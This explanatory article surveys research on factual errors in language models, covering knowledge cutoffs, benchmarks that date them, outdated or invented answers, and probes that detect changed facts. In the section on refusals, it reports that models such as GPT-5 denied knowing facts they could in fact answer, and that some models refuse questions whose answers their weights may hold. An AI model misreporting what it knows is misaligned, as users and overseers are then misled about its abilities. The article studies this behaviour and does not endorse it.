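# Where language models get facts wrong: recent events, specialist subjects and exact numbers

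## What does it mean for a model's errors to follow a pattern?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their answers to factual questions are false. Researchers often report that these false answers are concentrated in three areas: recent or recently changed facts, specialist subjects that few people write about, and exact details such as dates and figures.

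A model's errors follow a pattern when it gets questions that share some property, such as their field or the date of an event, wrong more often than comparable questions without that property. The pattern helps users decide which answers to check. It also gives developers a clue to the cause, but doesn't establish it, because several different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

### How a model comes to hold facts

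A language model is trained on a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (short words or parts of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", and treat the last word as one token. If the model gave "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, slightly to lower the penalty. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody enters facts into them directly. The weights come to hold a fact because it makes some text easier to predict, and what they hold in this way is the model's parametric memory.

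Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would leave errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a million birthdays in the training text do not help it predict one that the text never mentions. A sentence that begins "She was born on" still needs a date, and a model that fits the distribution of text will tend to supply one.

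After pretraining, developers adjust the weights further, for instance with human ratings of the model's replies, and then stop. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual sequence for an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains it on data up to a cutoff date, freezes the weights, evaluates it and releases it, and people then use the frozen version for months. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that a user's feedback in a chat session does not change the weights. Any correction stays in the text of that conversation, where the model can read it. Some products save notes from one chat and insert them into the next, but that too only changes what the model reads.

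Writing new facts into a model's weights as they come in is difficult because new training tends to damage what earlier training put there, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asking about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when it was trained on a single statement of each fact in two formats, and 46% when it was trained on 24 varied examples of each fact (rewordings, questions with answers, consequences). The model was small and most of the facts contradicted what it had learned before, so these numbers don't carry over to the largest systems.

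A closed-book question is one the model must answer from parametric memory alone, as in an exam without notes. With a search tool, the model writes a query, outside software runs it and adds the results to the model's input, and the model answers from that input. Fetching outside documents this way, from the web or a database, is called retrieval.

Memory and search are fairly separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from that year on one set of closed-book questions and another set to be answered with a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2% of the closed-book questions right and GPT-5 mini only 16.0%, but GPT-5 mini did better on the search questions, 67.9% to 63.9%. The two sets contain different questions, so the 52-point gap between GPT-5 mini's scores does not measure what search added. The change in the two models' order is more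 reliable evidence, because both answered the same questions within each set. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could search.

### One question, asked ten times

Engineers who build text-processing software have long sorted errors into two kinds. Systematic errors share a cause and recur wherever it is present, so one fix removes many of them. Random errors have no single root cause, and each would need its own fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) defines the two this way for software that extracts data from medical records. Language models add another source of randomness because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large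 Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also lists this source.

Asking again is therefore the simplest way to tell the two apart. A model asked ten times, in fresh conversations, who holds a certain ministry might name the same former minister every time. Asked ten times for the birthday of an obscure mathematician, it might give ten different dates. All twenty answers are wrong, but they seem to come from different faults. The weights strongly favour one name in the first case and no particular date in the second. A program that picked among 365 days at random would produce ten different dates in about 88% of such trials, and the same date ten times in about one trial in 10²³.

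Real cases come close to both extremes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, and the correct answer is 1. This second result falls between the two types because the answers varied but were always too high.

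*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent only if the model's single most likely answer and 15 more, drawn with randomness switched on, all mean the same thing. (With randomness off, the software takes the likeliest token each time, so the answers would match anyway.) As Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models increased in size, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones held steady or grew slightly. These models are older and smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the trend may not have continued. A large Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. If widespread myths in the training text explained most of these errors, the overlap would probably be larger.

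Varying the form of a question also helps distinguish consistent errors from guesses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) shuffled the answer options of a medical question. One Llama model kept changing its answer, while another chose the same wrong drug in every order. Across a whole medical test, changing the form of the prompt could change the answers to more than half the questions but hardly changed the overall score, so a stable score can hide a great deal of guessing on individual questions.

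The ten birthdays are random in that no cause explains why the model produced one date and not another. Similarly, Patterson and colleagues put invented content in a third category because no missing rule or odd input accounts for it. But if the model fails in this way on obscure people and hardly ever on famous ones, the failures as a group do have a cause and form a pattern. It seems better to ask separately whether the same wrong answer comes back when a question is repeated, and whether wrong answers, repeated or varying, are concentrated in one kind of question. Settling the second takes many questions and some statistics.

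### Three places where errors gather

Errors about recent office-holders are the plainest example of the first cluster. Anthropic says the training data for its model Claude Opus 4.8 ends in January 2026 and warns that its models may lack information about later events. If a country appointed a new finance minister in March 2026, the model would not have learned the name in training and could give the predecessor's name instead.

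The second cluster includes clauses of little-known statutes, such as the notice period that a provincial law on grazing rights requires. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text. It reports that models that do well on standardised bar exams frequently invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

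The third cluster concerns precision. Gallium melts at 29.8 °C. In conversation, most people would accept "about 30". An answer of 30.2 °C is only slightly less accurate, but a test that requires one decimal place must mark it wrong. Some errors in this cluster may therefore come from stricter marking rather than weaker memory.

A single question can involve a recent event, a specialist subject and an exact number. Suppose a small town's council changed its daily parking fine last month, and someone asks for the new amount to the cent. The change is recent, almost nobody has written about it, and only one figure is correct. Badhe and colleagues likewise note that the specialist and temporal kinds of rare knowledge are not mutually exclusive and often interact. A high error rate on exact figures could therefore be due to the rarity of the subject matter, if the figures in the test happen to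 come from obscure subjects.

### What could have gone wrong

Behind any one wrong answer there are at least seven candidate causes.

1. The fact was absent from the training data, because it is newer than the data or because nobody put it in a text that the developer collected. Encoding, which means whether the weights hold a fact at all, was then impossible.

2. The fact was present but rare. Each appearance in the text moves the weights only a little, and later training can overwrite the change. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can produce it. Frequency is not everything, though: *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that the moment at which a fact turns up during training may matter too. So does room. According to the research that *Towards Understanding Continual Factual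 Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) summarises, the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

3. The weights hold the fact, but recall fails. Recall is the production of a stored fact from memory when someone asks for it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can tell where Oasis played their first gig but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

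4. The fact has changed. The model reproduces correctly what its training text contained, and the world has moved on.

5. Search did not find the fact. The model may not have searched, the query may have missed, or the page that came back may itself have been out of date. Ganesh and colleagues add that retrieval is sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so that it can bring in inconsistencies of its own while it lowers the number of errors overall.

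6. The model guessed when it should have abstained. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Most tests give it no credit, as Kalai and colleagues stress: a blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none. Whether a model could do better depends partly on its calibration, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of it.

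7. The test is wrong. The reference answer may be outdated, the question may have two defensible answers, or the grader may slip. Kalai and colleagues note that language models do the grading in several popular tests and may sometimes pass a bluff as correct. Calderon and colleagues, whose own questions came from an automated pipeline with strict filters, still checked the result by hand and threw out a little under 2% of the facts. That is a small share, but such faults probably gather in the same places as the models' errors, since reference answers on recent facts go out of date and exact figures invite disputes over rounding.

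Training text also contains plain falsehoods, which models can repeat. Developers' later adjustments remove some of these, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in particular.

The first five causes explain why a model fails to give the right answer. The sixth explains why it gives a wrong one instead, so it usually accompanies one of the others. The first three are hard to tell apart from outside. Calderon and colleagues observe that a wrong answer looks the same whether encoding or recall failed, although more training data or a larger model would help with encoding, while better use of what the model already holds would help with recall. O'Neill and colleagues saw this difference in their experiment. By the end, the model failed every question about some of the invented facts, yet it still assigned a higher probability to the sentences stating them than it had before training.

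Ten identical wrong answers suggest an outdated fact, but guesses can also be consistent, because a model with little evidence tends to give the answer that is most common in similar text. If a model gives the parking fine as $50.00 ten times in a row, that could be last year's fine or just the most common amount for parking fines.

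## When does a model's knowledge really end?

No model can have learned a fact that is newer than its training data. In practice, though, a model's data has several end dates, which can be years apart, so comparing the date of a fact with just one of them may not show whether this caused an error.

The reported cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge of a particular source or subject demonstrably extends, so one model can have many effective cutoffs. Someone with a tax question needs the effective cutoff for tax, because a model with a reported cutoff in 2023 may still give the 2022 rules if most of its training text on tax describes them.

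Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, lists two official dates for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2025 for its training data and February 2025 for its reliable knowledge. Alibaba gives no explicit date for its Qwen models. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's public summary for V4-Flash says only that DeepSeek collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date. The release date is a safer upper limit, since most developers don't change a model's weights after release. Even then, newer facts can reach the model through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

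Self-reported cutoffs are much worse evidence. A model has no access to a record of its own training, so when asked for its cutoff it gives whatever date its weights make likely, as it would with any other question. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, almost three years too early. The smaller GPT-OSS model and an unrelated model, OpenChat, gave the same month. September 2021 is the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model that people have written a great deal about, so these later models may have been repeating statements about it from their training data.

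### Eighty-five versions of one article

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs without asking the models anything. They measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty per token in a text. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if that probability is 0.01. A low perplexity usually means that the model was trained on the text or something close to it.

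The researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded 85 monthly versions of each, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, because an editor might, for example, have turned an article into a redirect for a few weeks. They averaged the rest and rescaled the averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

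Suppose the article on a football club names one manager until 2019 and another from then on. A model trained mostly on the older text gives the old name a higher probability, so the older versions have a lower perplexity. One article is weak evidence, but the curve of perplexity by version date became stable once the researchers used more than about 50. The low point is often broad, so the result is better read as a range of dates than as a single month.

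To check the method, the researchers used models whose training data is public. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, which includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from around that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. FalconRW's builders excluded every page from wikipedia.org, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because other websites carry copies of the articles.

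### Old pages and their copies

Two faults in the training data explain these early dates. Developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes large samples of the web at intervals, and a sample from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has changed for years. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for text resembling their Wikipedia articles and matched each result to the closest monthly version of the article. More than 80% of the results were versions from before 2023, and these heavily outnumbered the text from the one recent copy of Wikipedia in the data.

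Failed deduplication makes this worse. Developers run software to remove repeated text, but it misses copies that differ in trivial ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. The builders of C4, another large web collection, tried to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but the researchers still found two documents that differed only in blank characters. Older versions of a document tend to have more of these copies, so missing them makes the effective cutoff earlier.

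A comparison between two versions of Pythia supports this account. One was trained on the Pile, which by design includes three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The other was trained on a deduplicated Pile without the extra copies, and its effective cutoff was earlier and less distinct. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version the model is trained on, and adding one recent copy may change it very little.

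These checks were possible only because the training data was open. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute behind the open OLMo models, Marone says the team ran the same analysis on some closed models but couldn't verify the results. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which companies often don't release. And it measures how well a model fits the wording of old pages, so a model might fit a 2019 article best and still give the right answer about 2022.

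The models in *Dated Data* are old, but newer training data still contains the kind of repetition that holds effective cutoffs back. FineWeb is a more recent collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that only 30–40% of the web addresses in its 2024 and 2025 samples had never appeared in an earlier sample. The rest had been collected before, though the pages may have changed since. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each sample but deliberately kept those between samples, because removing them had made the resulting models worse.

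### Questions nobody could have answered in advance

LLMLagBench only asks a model questions, so it can test closed models as well. Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They reviewed the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, looking for events that nobody could have predicted. For example, they accepted the date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive but rejected the date of the Queen's funeral, because it was public beforehand.

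Each model was asked all 1,713 questions and told to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" where that applied. A DeepSeek model graded each answer against the reference answer, giving 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial agreement and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with two human annotators' grades (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). Refusals were counted separately. All the questions come from British and American news outlets, over half of them from the Independent and the Daily Mail, so the results reflect knowledge of English-language news.

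Sorted by date, the scores ought to be high up to some point and low after it. To find that point the researchers used PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm for detecting changepoints, which are dates at which the average level of a series shifts. PELT cuts the series into segments, draws a flat line through the mean of each, and adds up the squared distances of the scores from their lines. More segments always fit at least as well, so every changepoint costs a fixed penalty, and the algorithm looks for the division with the lowest total:

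total = squared error within the segments + penalty × number of changepoints.

For example, six monthly averages might be 1.6, 1.5, 1.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. With a single segment, the mean is 0.92 and the squared error is about 2.55. A cut after the third month gives two segments with means of 1.57 and 0.27, and the error falls to about 0.01. If each cut adds a penalty of 0.5, the total is 2.55 without a cut and 0.51 with one. Cutting a month earlier or later raises the total to 1.85 or 1.72. A second cut could reduce the error by at most 0.01 but would add another 0.5 to the penalty, so PELT reports one changepoint. The algorithm is called "pruned" because, as it moves along the series, it permanently discards cutting points that can no longer be part of the best division.

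The result depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 3 instead of 0.5, PELT would find no changepoint in the same six numbers. This kind of PELT also fits only flat lines, so it turns slopes into steps. For example, the evenly falling scores 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 have a squared error of 0.70 as one segment and 0.16 as two. Adding the 0.5 penalty for the break brings the two-segment total to 0.66, which is still below 0.70, so PELT reports a break in the middle of a steady decline.

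### Three models and a suspicious February

xAI's Grok-4 comes closest to the simple picture of a single cutoff. Its scores averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, while refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. PELT placed two changepoints close together, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues treat them as one boundary. This boundary agrees with the November 2024 cutoff that xAI reports, but the cutoff date Grok-4 gave was in late 2023.

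GPT-OSS-120B had one changepoint, in September 2023, where its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that its reliable knowledge ends there, although OpenAI's reported date is in mid-2024. But on their online leaderboard, its average is 0.79 for events of 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. This decline looks gradual rather than sudden, so the exact month probably means little.

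Claude Sonnet 4 had two changepoints, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its averages were 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The later changepoint fits Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one arose because Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text.

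Their own results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot, have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other. The questions may have become harder. Nearly every model on the leaderboard also dips in August 2021, though no model's training data ended then, and with about thirty questions a month, a few difficult ones are enough to cause a dip. Or the web text all these developers share may contain less about events from 2023 onwards. Cheng and colleagues mention, for instance, that Common Crawl has stopped collecting New York Times articles and removed them from recent samples. Grok-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have no break in February 2023, so the answers were available to learn.

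Anthropic may still have added newer text later. Claude Sonnet 4's monthly score falls to 0.54 for April 2024, then recovers to 1.21 for November 2024, just before the final collapse. Extra text from late 2024 would explain that recovery, but a change in the questions or a steady decline in the amount of data would not.

The effective cutoff also depends on the model's size. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the last changepoint is in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found the same low point in perplexity for small and large versions of Pythia and LLaMA. The two comparisons use different models, but another plausible reason for the difference is that a small model can absorb the general wording of recent text without storing enough of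 it to answer questions.

### Why scores sag before the cutoff

The leaderboard has moved on to some later models, though the newest dates from December 2025.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Changepoints in news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
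| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not listed | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | not listed | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | not listed | August 2022, January 2025 |

GPT-5's score fell from 1.86 on events of May 2024 to 0.91 on those of July and 0.51 on those of September, the last month before its reported cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 1.50 on events of December 2024 to 0.62 on those of February 2025 and 0.21 on those of March, although its reported training data continues for five months after that.

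This happens because people keep writing about an event for years. Reporters cover the trial and the anniversary, Wikipedia editors expand the article, and other sites copy it. Suppose 100 pages mention an event in its first month and 10 more appear each month after that. If the event happened two years before the training data ends, the data can contain 330 pages about it, compared with 100 for an event from the final month. Since models recall rarely mentioned facts less well, accuracy declines towards the cutoff even if the developer collects every available page. Researchers have also seen a gradual decline for medical guidelines.

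This early decline isn't inevitable. Gemini 3 Pro stayed near its usual level for events up to November 2024 (1.57), then fell to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025, its reported cutoff. Perhaps a sufficiently capable model needs fewer mentions of an event to learn about it, or perhaps Google gave recent text extra weight in training. Google hasn't published enough about its training data to tell.

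### Missing knowledge or trained caution?

Refusals make all these dates less certain. Developers train models to decline questions about events after the cutoff, and a refusal scores 0 on LLMLagBench whether or not the weights contain the answer. Some of the drops in score could therefore reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge this and publish refusal rates alongside the scores, so readers can roughly check for this effect.

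Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions from before February 2023 and 46.8% of those from the following period. If every refusal scored 0, its average on the questions it did answer was 1.25 ÷ 0.713 = 1.75 before the break and 0.93 ÷ 0.532 = 1.75 after it, so the increase in refusals accounts for the entire first drop in its average score. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 0.77 before its break and 0.28 after it, so its answers themselves got worse.

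Claude's figures don't prove that it was hiding knowledge, because a model that lacked the answers and said so would produce the same figures. Telling the two apart requires making the model answer anyway. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy. In a typical question, the model had to pick the inflation rate for a given month from four values. In a separate run, it also had to say whether it knew the value or was guessing. The researchers left out the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and adjusted for how often the Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged. After that, guessing would get about 27% of the questions right.

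GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it still got 75% right for the period in which it demonstrably had knowledge, but only 33%, close to guessing, for the period after that. So a model can know many of the facts it denies knowing from before its effective cutoff, but hardly any from after it. Recognising the right value among four is easier than producing it, so an open question might have revealed less knowledge.

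An accidental comparison in LLMLagBench supports the same conclusion for the period after the cutoff. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly all questions about 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. A Polish model built from it by further training was more willing to answer, but gave few correct answers. On 252 questions from after its cutoff, it scored 0 on 81% and full marks on 8%, some of them presumably lucky guesses.

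On this evidence, missing data causes the final collapse in most models, whether they refuse to answer or invent something. Caution could plausibly explain the smaller, earlier drops in models that refuse a lot, such as Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody seems to have settled this by forcing the model to answer the questions it declined.

### What is known about the models of 2026

LLMLagBench can't yet date the knowledge cutoffs of the current generation of models. Its questions stop in October 2025, so a model with data up to mid-2026 might do well on them to the end and show no final break in accuracy.

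*FinCutBench* covers 2026 models, but only for financial facts, and its measured dates are close to the official ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, both are March 2026. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the training data, reliable knowledge and measured knowledge all end in June 2026. The older Haiku 4.5 had a measured boundary of February 2025, which matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge and is five months before the end of its training data. GPT-6 Astra's measured boundary is June 2026, two months after the official date of 30 April, perhaps because later stages of training used newer text.

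That is better agreement than in most of the older models, but it may not extend to other subjects. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions fell to chance after mid-2021. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the same model's knowledge lasted until September 2023, and Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023. A single model can have effective cutoffs more than two years apart. Google states a general cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some domains.

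### Can further training move the date?

If a model's knowledge ends too early, a developer could keep training it on newer text, which researchers call continued pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues saw severe forgetting when they trained a small model on invented facts one after another. In a test closer to what a developer would do, Öncel and colleagues took six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on educational web pages gathered after each model's cutoff. They then asked the models true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

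Five of the six models improved on events after the original cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. OLMo2-7B gained the most, 0.09, while the smallest Llama model got slightly worse. Models originally trained on more text for their size tended to gain less, though six models is a small sample. Knowledge of older events also improved, by 0.027 on average. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to Common Crawl revisiting pages, which meant the models trained on much of the old material again.

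The averages hide many changes in individual answers. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B correctly answered 11.8% that it had previously got wrong, and missed 6.0% that it had previously got right. On true-or-false questions, the figures were 25.3% and 13.1%. Many of those changes are probably due to guessing, since random guesses would get half of the true-or-false questions right.

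It is less clear that the models learned the new facts. To rule out memorisation of articles, Öncel and colleagues also used questions from pages published after the last of the new training text. Five of the six models improved on these too, by 0.028 on average. Training can't have taught them about events that hadn't been reported yet, so a good part of the 0.043 gain may reflect fresher background knowledge or more practice with this kind of text. But the advantage did grow for more recent events, as one would expect if the training had helped the models keep up with events.

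Later training can shift the result again. After training the models on the new text, the researchers trained two of them on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a common step before release. This reduced the gain in Llama-3.1-8B and increased it in OLMo2-7B. To find where a model's knowledge ends, a developer therefore has to test the version that people will use.

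## What does a model answer when the fact has changed?

Many facts change over time, such as who coaches a football club, what a medical society advises and what a statute says. When a fact changes after a model's effective cutoff, the model's answer depends on what it learned before the change, so a wrong answer is a clue to why the model made the error.

### Checking a wrong answer against a timeline

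In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as a list of holders, each with a start and end date. The correct answer for any date is whoever held the position then. They classify a wrong answer by checking whether the name is on the list and whether that holder had already left by the model's cutoff. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model whose cutoff they put at September 2022.

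| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Type of error | Label used by Elbadry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | stale recall | obsolete-current |
| Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | older holder | stale recall |
| Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | anachronism | anachronism |
| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | confabulation | confabulation |

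The Pennsylvania answer is a straightforward case of stale recall. Tom Wolf was governor when the training data ended, and Josh Shapiro took over a few months later. Newer training data would probably correct the error.

The model named Toshiba as the owner of the laptop maker Dynabook, although Sharp owned it by 2020, two years before the model's training cutoff. This error is an anachronism, an outdated answer about a change that the training period already covers. Newer data might not help much here, because the training data probably already included text about Sharp's ownership. A likely reason for the error is that old pages heavily outnumber recent ones in training data, as Cheng and colleagues found.

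The PSG answer has both faults. Llama-2 couldn't have learned the correct answer, Luis Enrique, because he arrived in 2023 and its data ended in September 2022. It also missed the latest coach its data covered. Thomas Tuchel left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020, and the club appointed two more coaches before the data ended. Elbadry and colleagues use "stale recall" only for this kind of answer, so their figures for it leave out cases like Pennsylvania.

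In a confabulation, the model names someone who never held the office. A model can also give an answer that is too new for the date in the question. For example, it might name Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2014, though he took office in 2015. This error matters more in medicine and law, where people often need to know which rule applied in the past.

A changed fact can also spoil an answer when the user didn't ask about the change. A model asked to suggest a veteran British computer scientist to write a foreword might name Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) found in *BlindToChange* that even models with web search often miss such changes unless the user asks about them directly.

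### Invented names outnumber outdated ones

Elbadry and colleagues assembled 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies or other assets. They took the dates from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata, an open database, and asked about years from 2010 to 2026. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

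Together, the six models gave about 2,990 wrong answers on changed facts. Of these, 13% named the holder at the cutoff and 15% named an earlier one. The other 72% matched nobody on the list, so these models invented a name far more often than they repeated an outdated one.

The models probably confabulated so often largely because the subjects were obscure. They answered only 8% to 24% of questions correctly even where the fact hadn't changed, which suggests that they had never learned many of the old answers and so couldn't repeat them. Gemma-2-9B did best on unchanged facts, and 52% of its wrong answers on changed facts were confabulations. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which did worst on unchanged facts, the share was 86%. A larger model that has learned more of the old answers may therefore give proportionally more outdated answers and fewer invented ones. The counts of confabulations may also be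 somewhat too high, since they include any real holder missing from Wikidata and any name that the matching software failed to recognise.

### Can a model's activations reveal a changed fact?

In 2024, *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) reported that there were no studies on detecting outdated knowledge in language models. Elbadry and colleagues looked for a sign of it in the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1:

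score = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers read the activations at the start of the model's answer. They chose the weights so that changed facts scored high and unchanged facts scored low, and set aside a fifth of the facts for testing.

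They measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose three changed facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.5 and 0.2. The changed fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would give 1.

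The probes reached 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.57. Some measure how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, or whether ten sampled answers agree. Others probe the model's activations to predict uncertainty or recognise true statements.

The methods did poorly partly because models can give outdated answers with high confidence. About 31% of the older-holder answers were more confident than the median correct answer. The methods also had the unusual task of separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Because the models got most of the unchanged ones wrong too, even a perfect detector of wrong answers might have scored poorly. Uncertainty was still of some use in identifying errors. Average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged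 facts, 1.99 for older-holder answers and 2.93 for confabulations.

### Was the probe just reading the year?

The answer to a question can change after the cutoff only if the question is about a later year. A probe could therefore do well by scoring any question that contains "2026" high and any that contains "2014" low. To prevent this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested their probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The question "Who coaches this club in 2026?" is then asked both about clubs that have changed coach and about clubs that haven't.

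The scores of 0.83 to 0.95 come from this stricter test. Without the restriction, they were 0.94 to 0.98. The score of the probe for Gemma-2-9B fell the most, from 0.96 to 0.83. The restriction probably doesn't remove the clue entirely, because even among years after the cutoff, a later year leaves more time for the fact to change.

The researchers then ran a cross-cutoff experiment. They chose facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models and gave both models the same questions. For example, PSG appointed Luis Enrique in July 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff but before Llama-3.1's cutoff in December 2023. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score was between 0.975 and 0.998. A probe that responded only to the wording of the question or the fame of the club should have given both models similar scores.

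This result may overstate how well the probes work on new facts. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have learned to treat the same question differently. Some comparisons also used as many as 985 questions, but a fifth of the full set is only about 700, so at least some of the questions must have come from the facts used for training.

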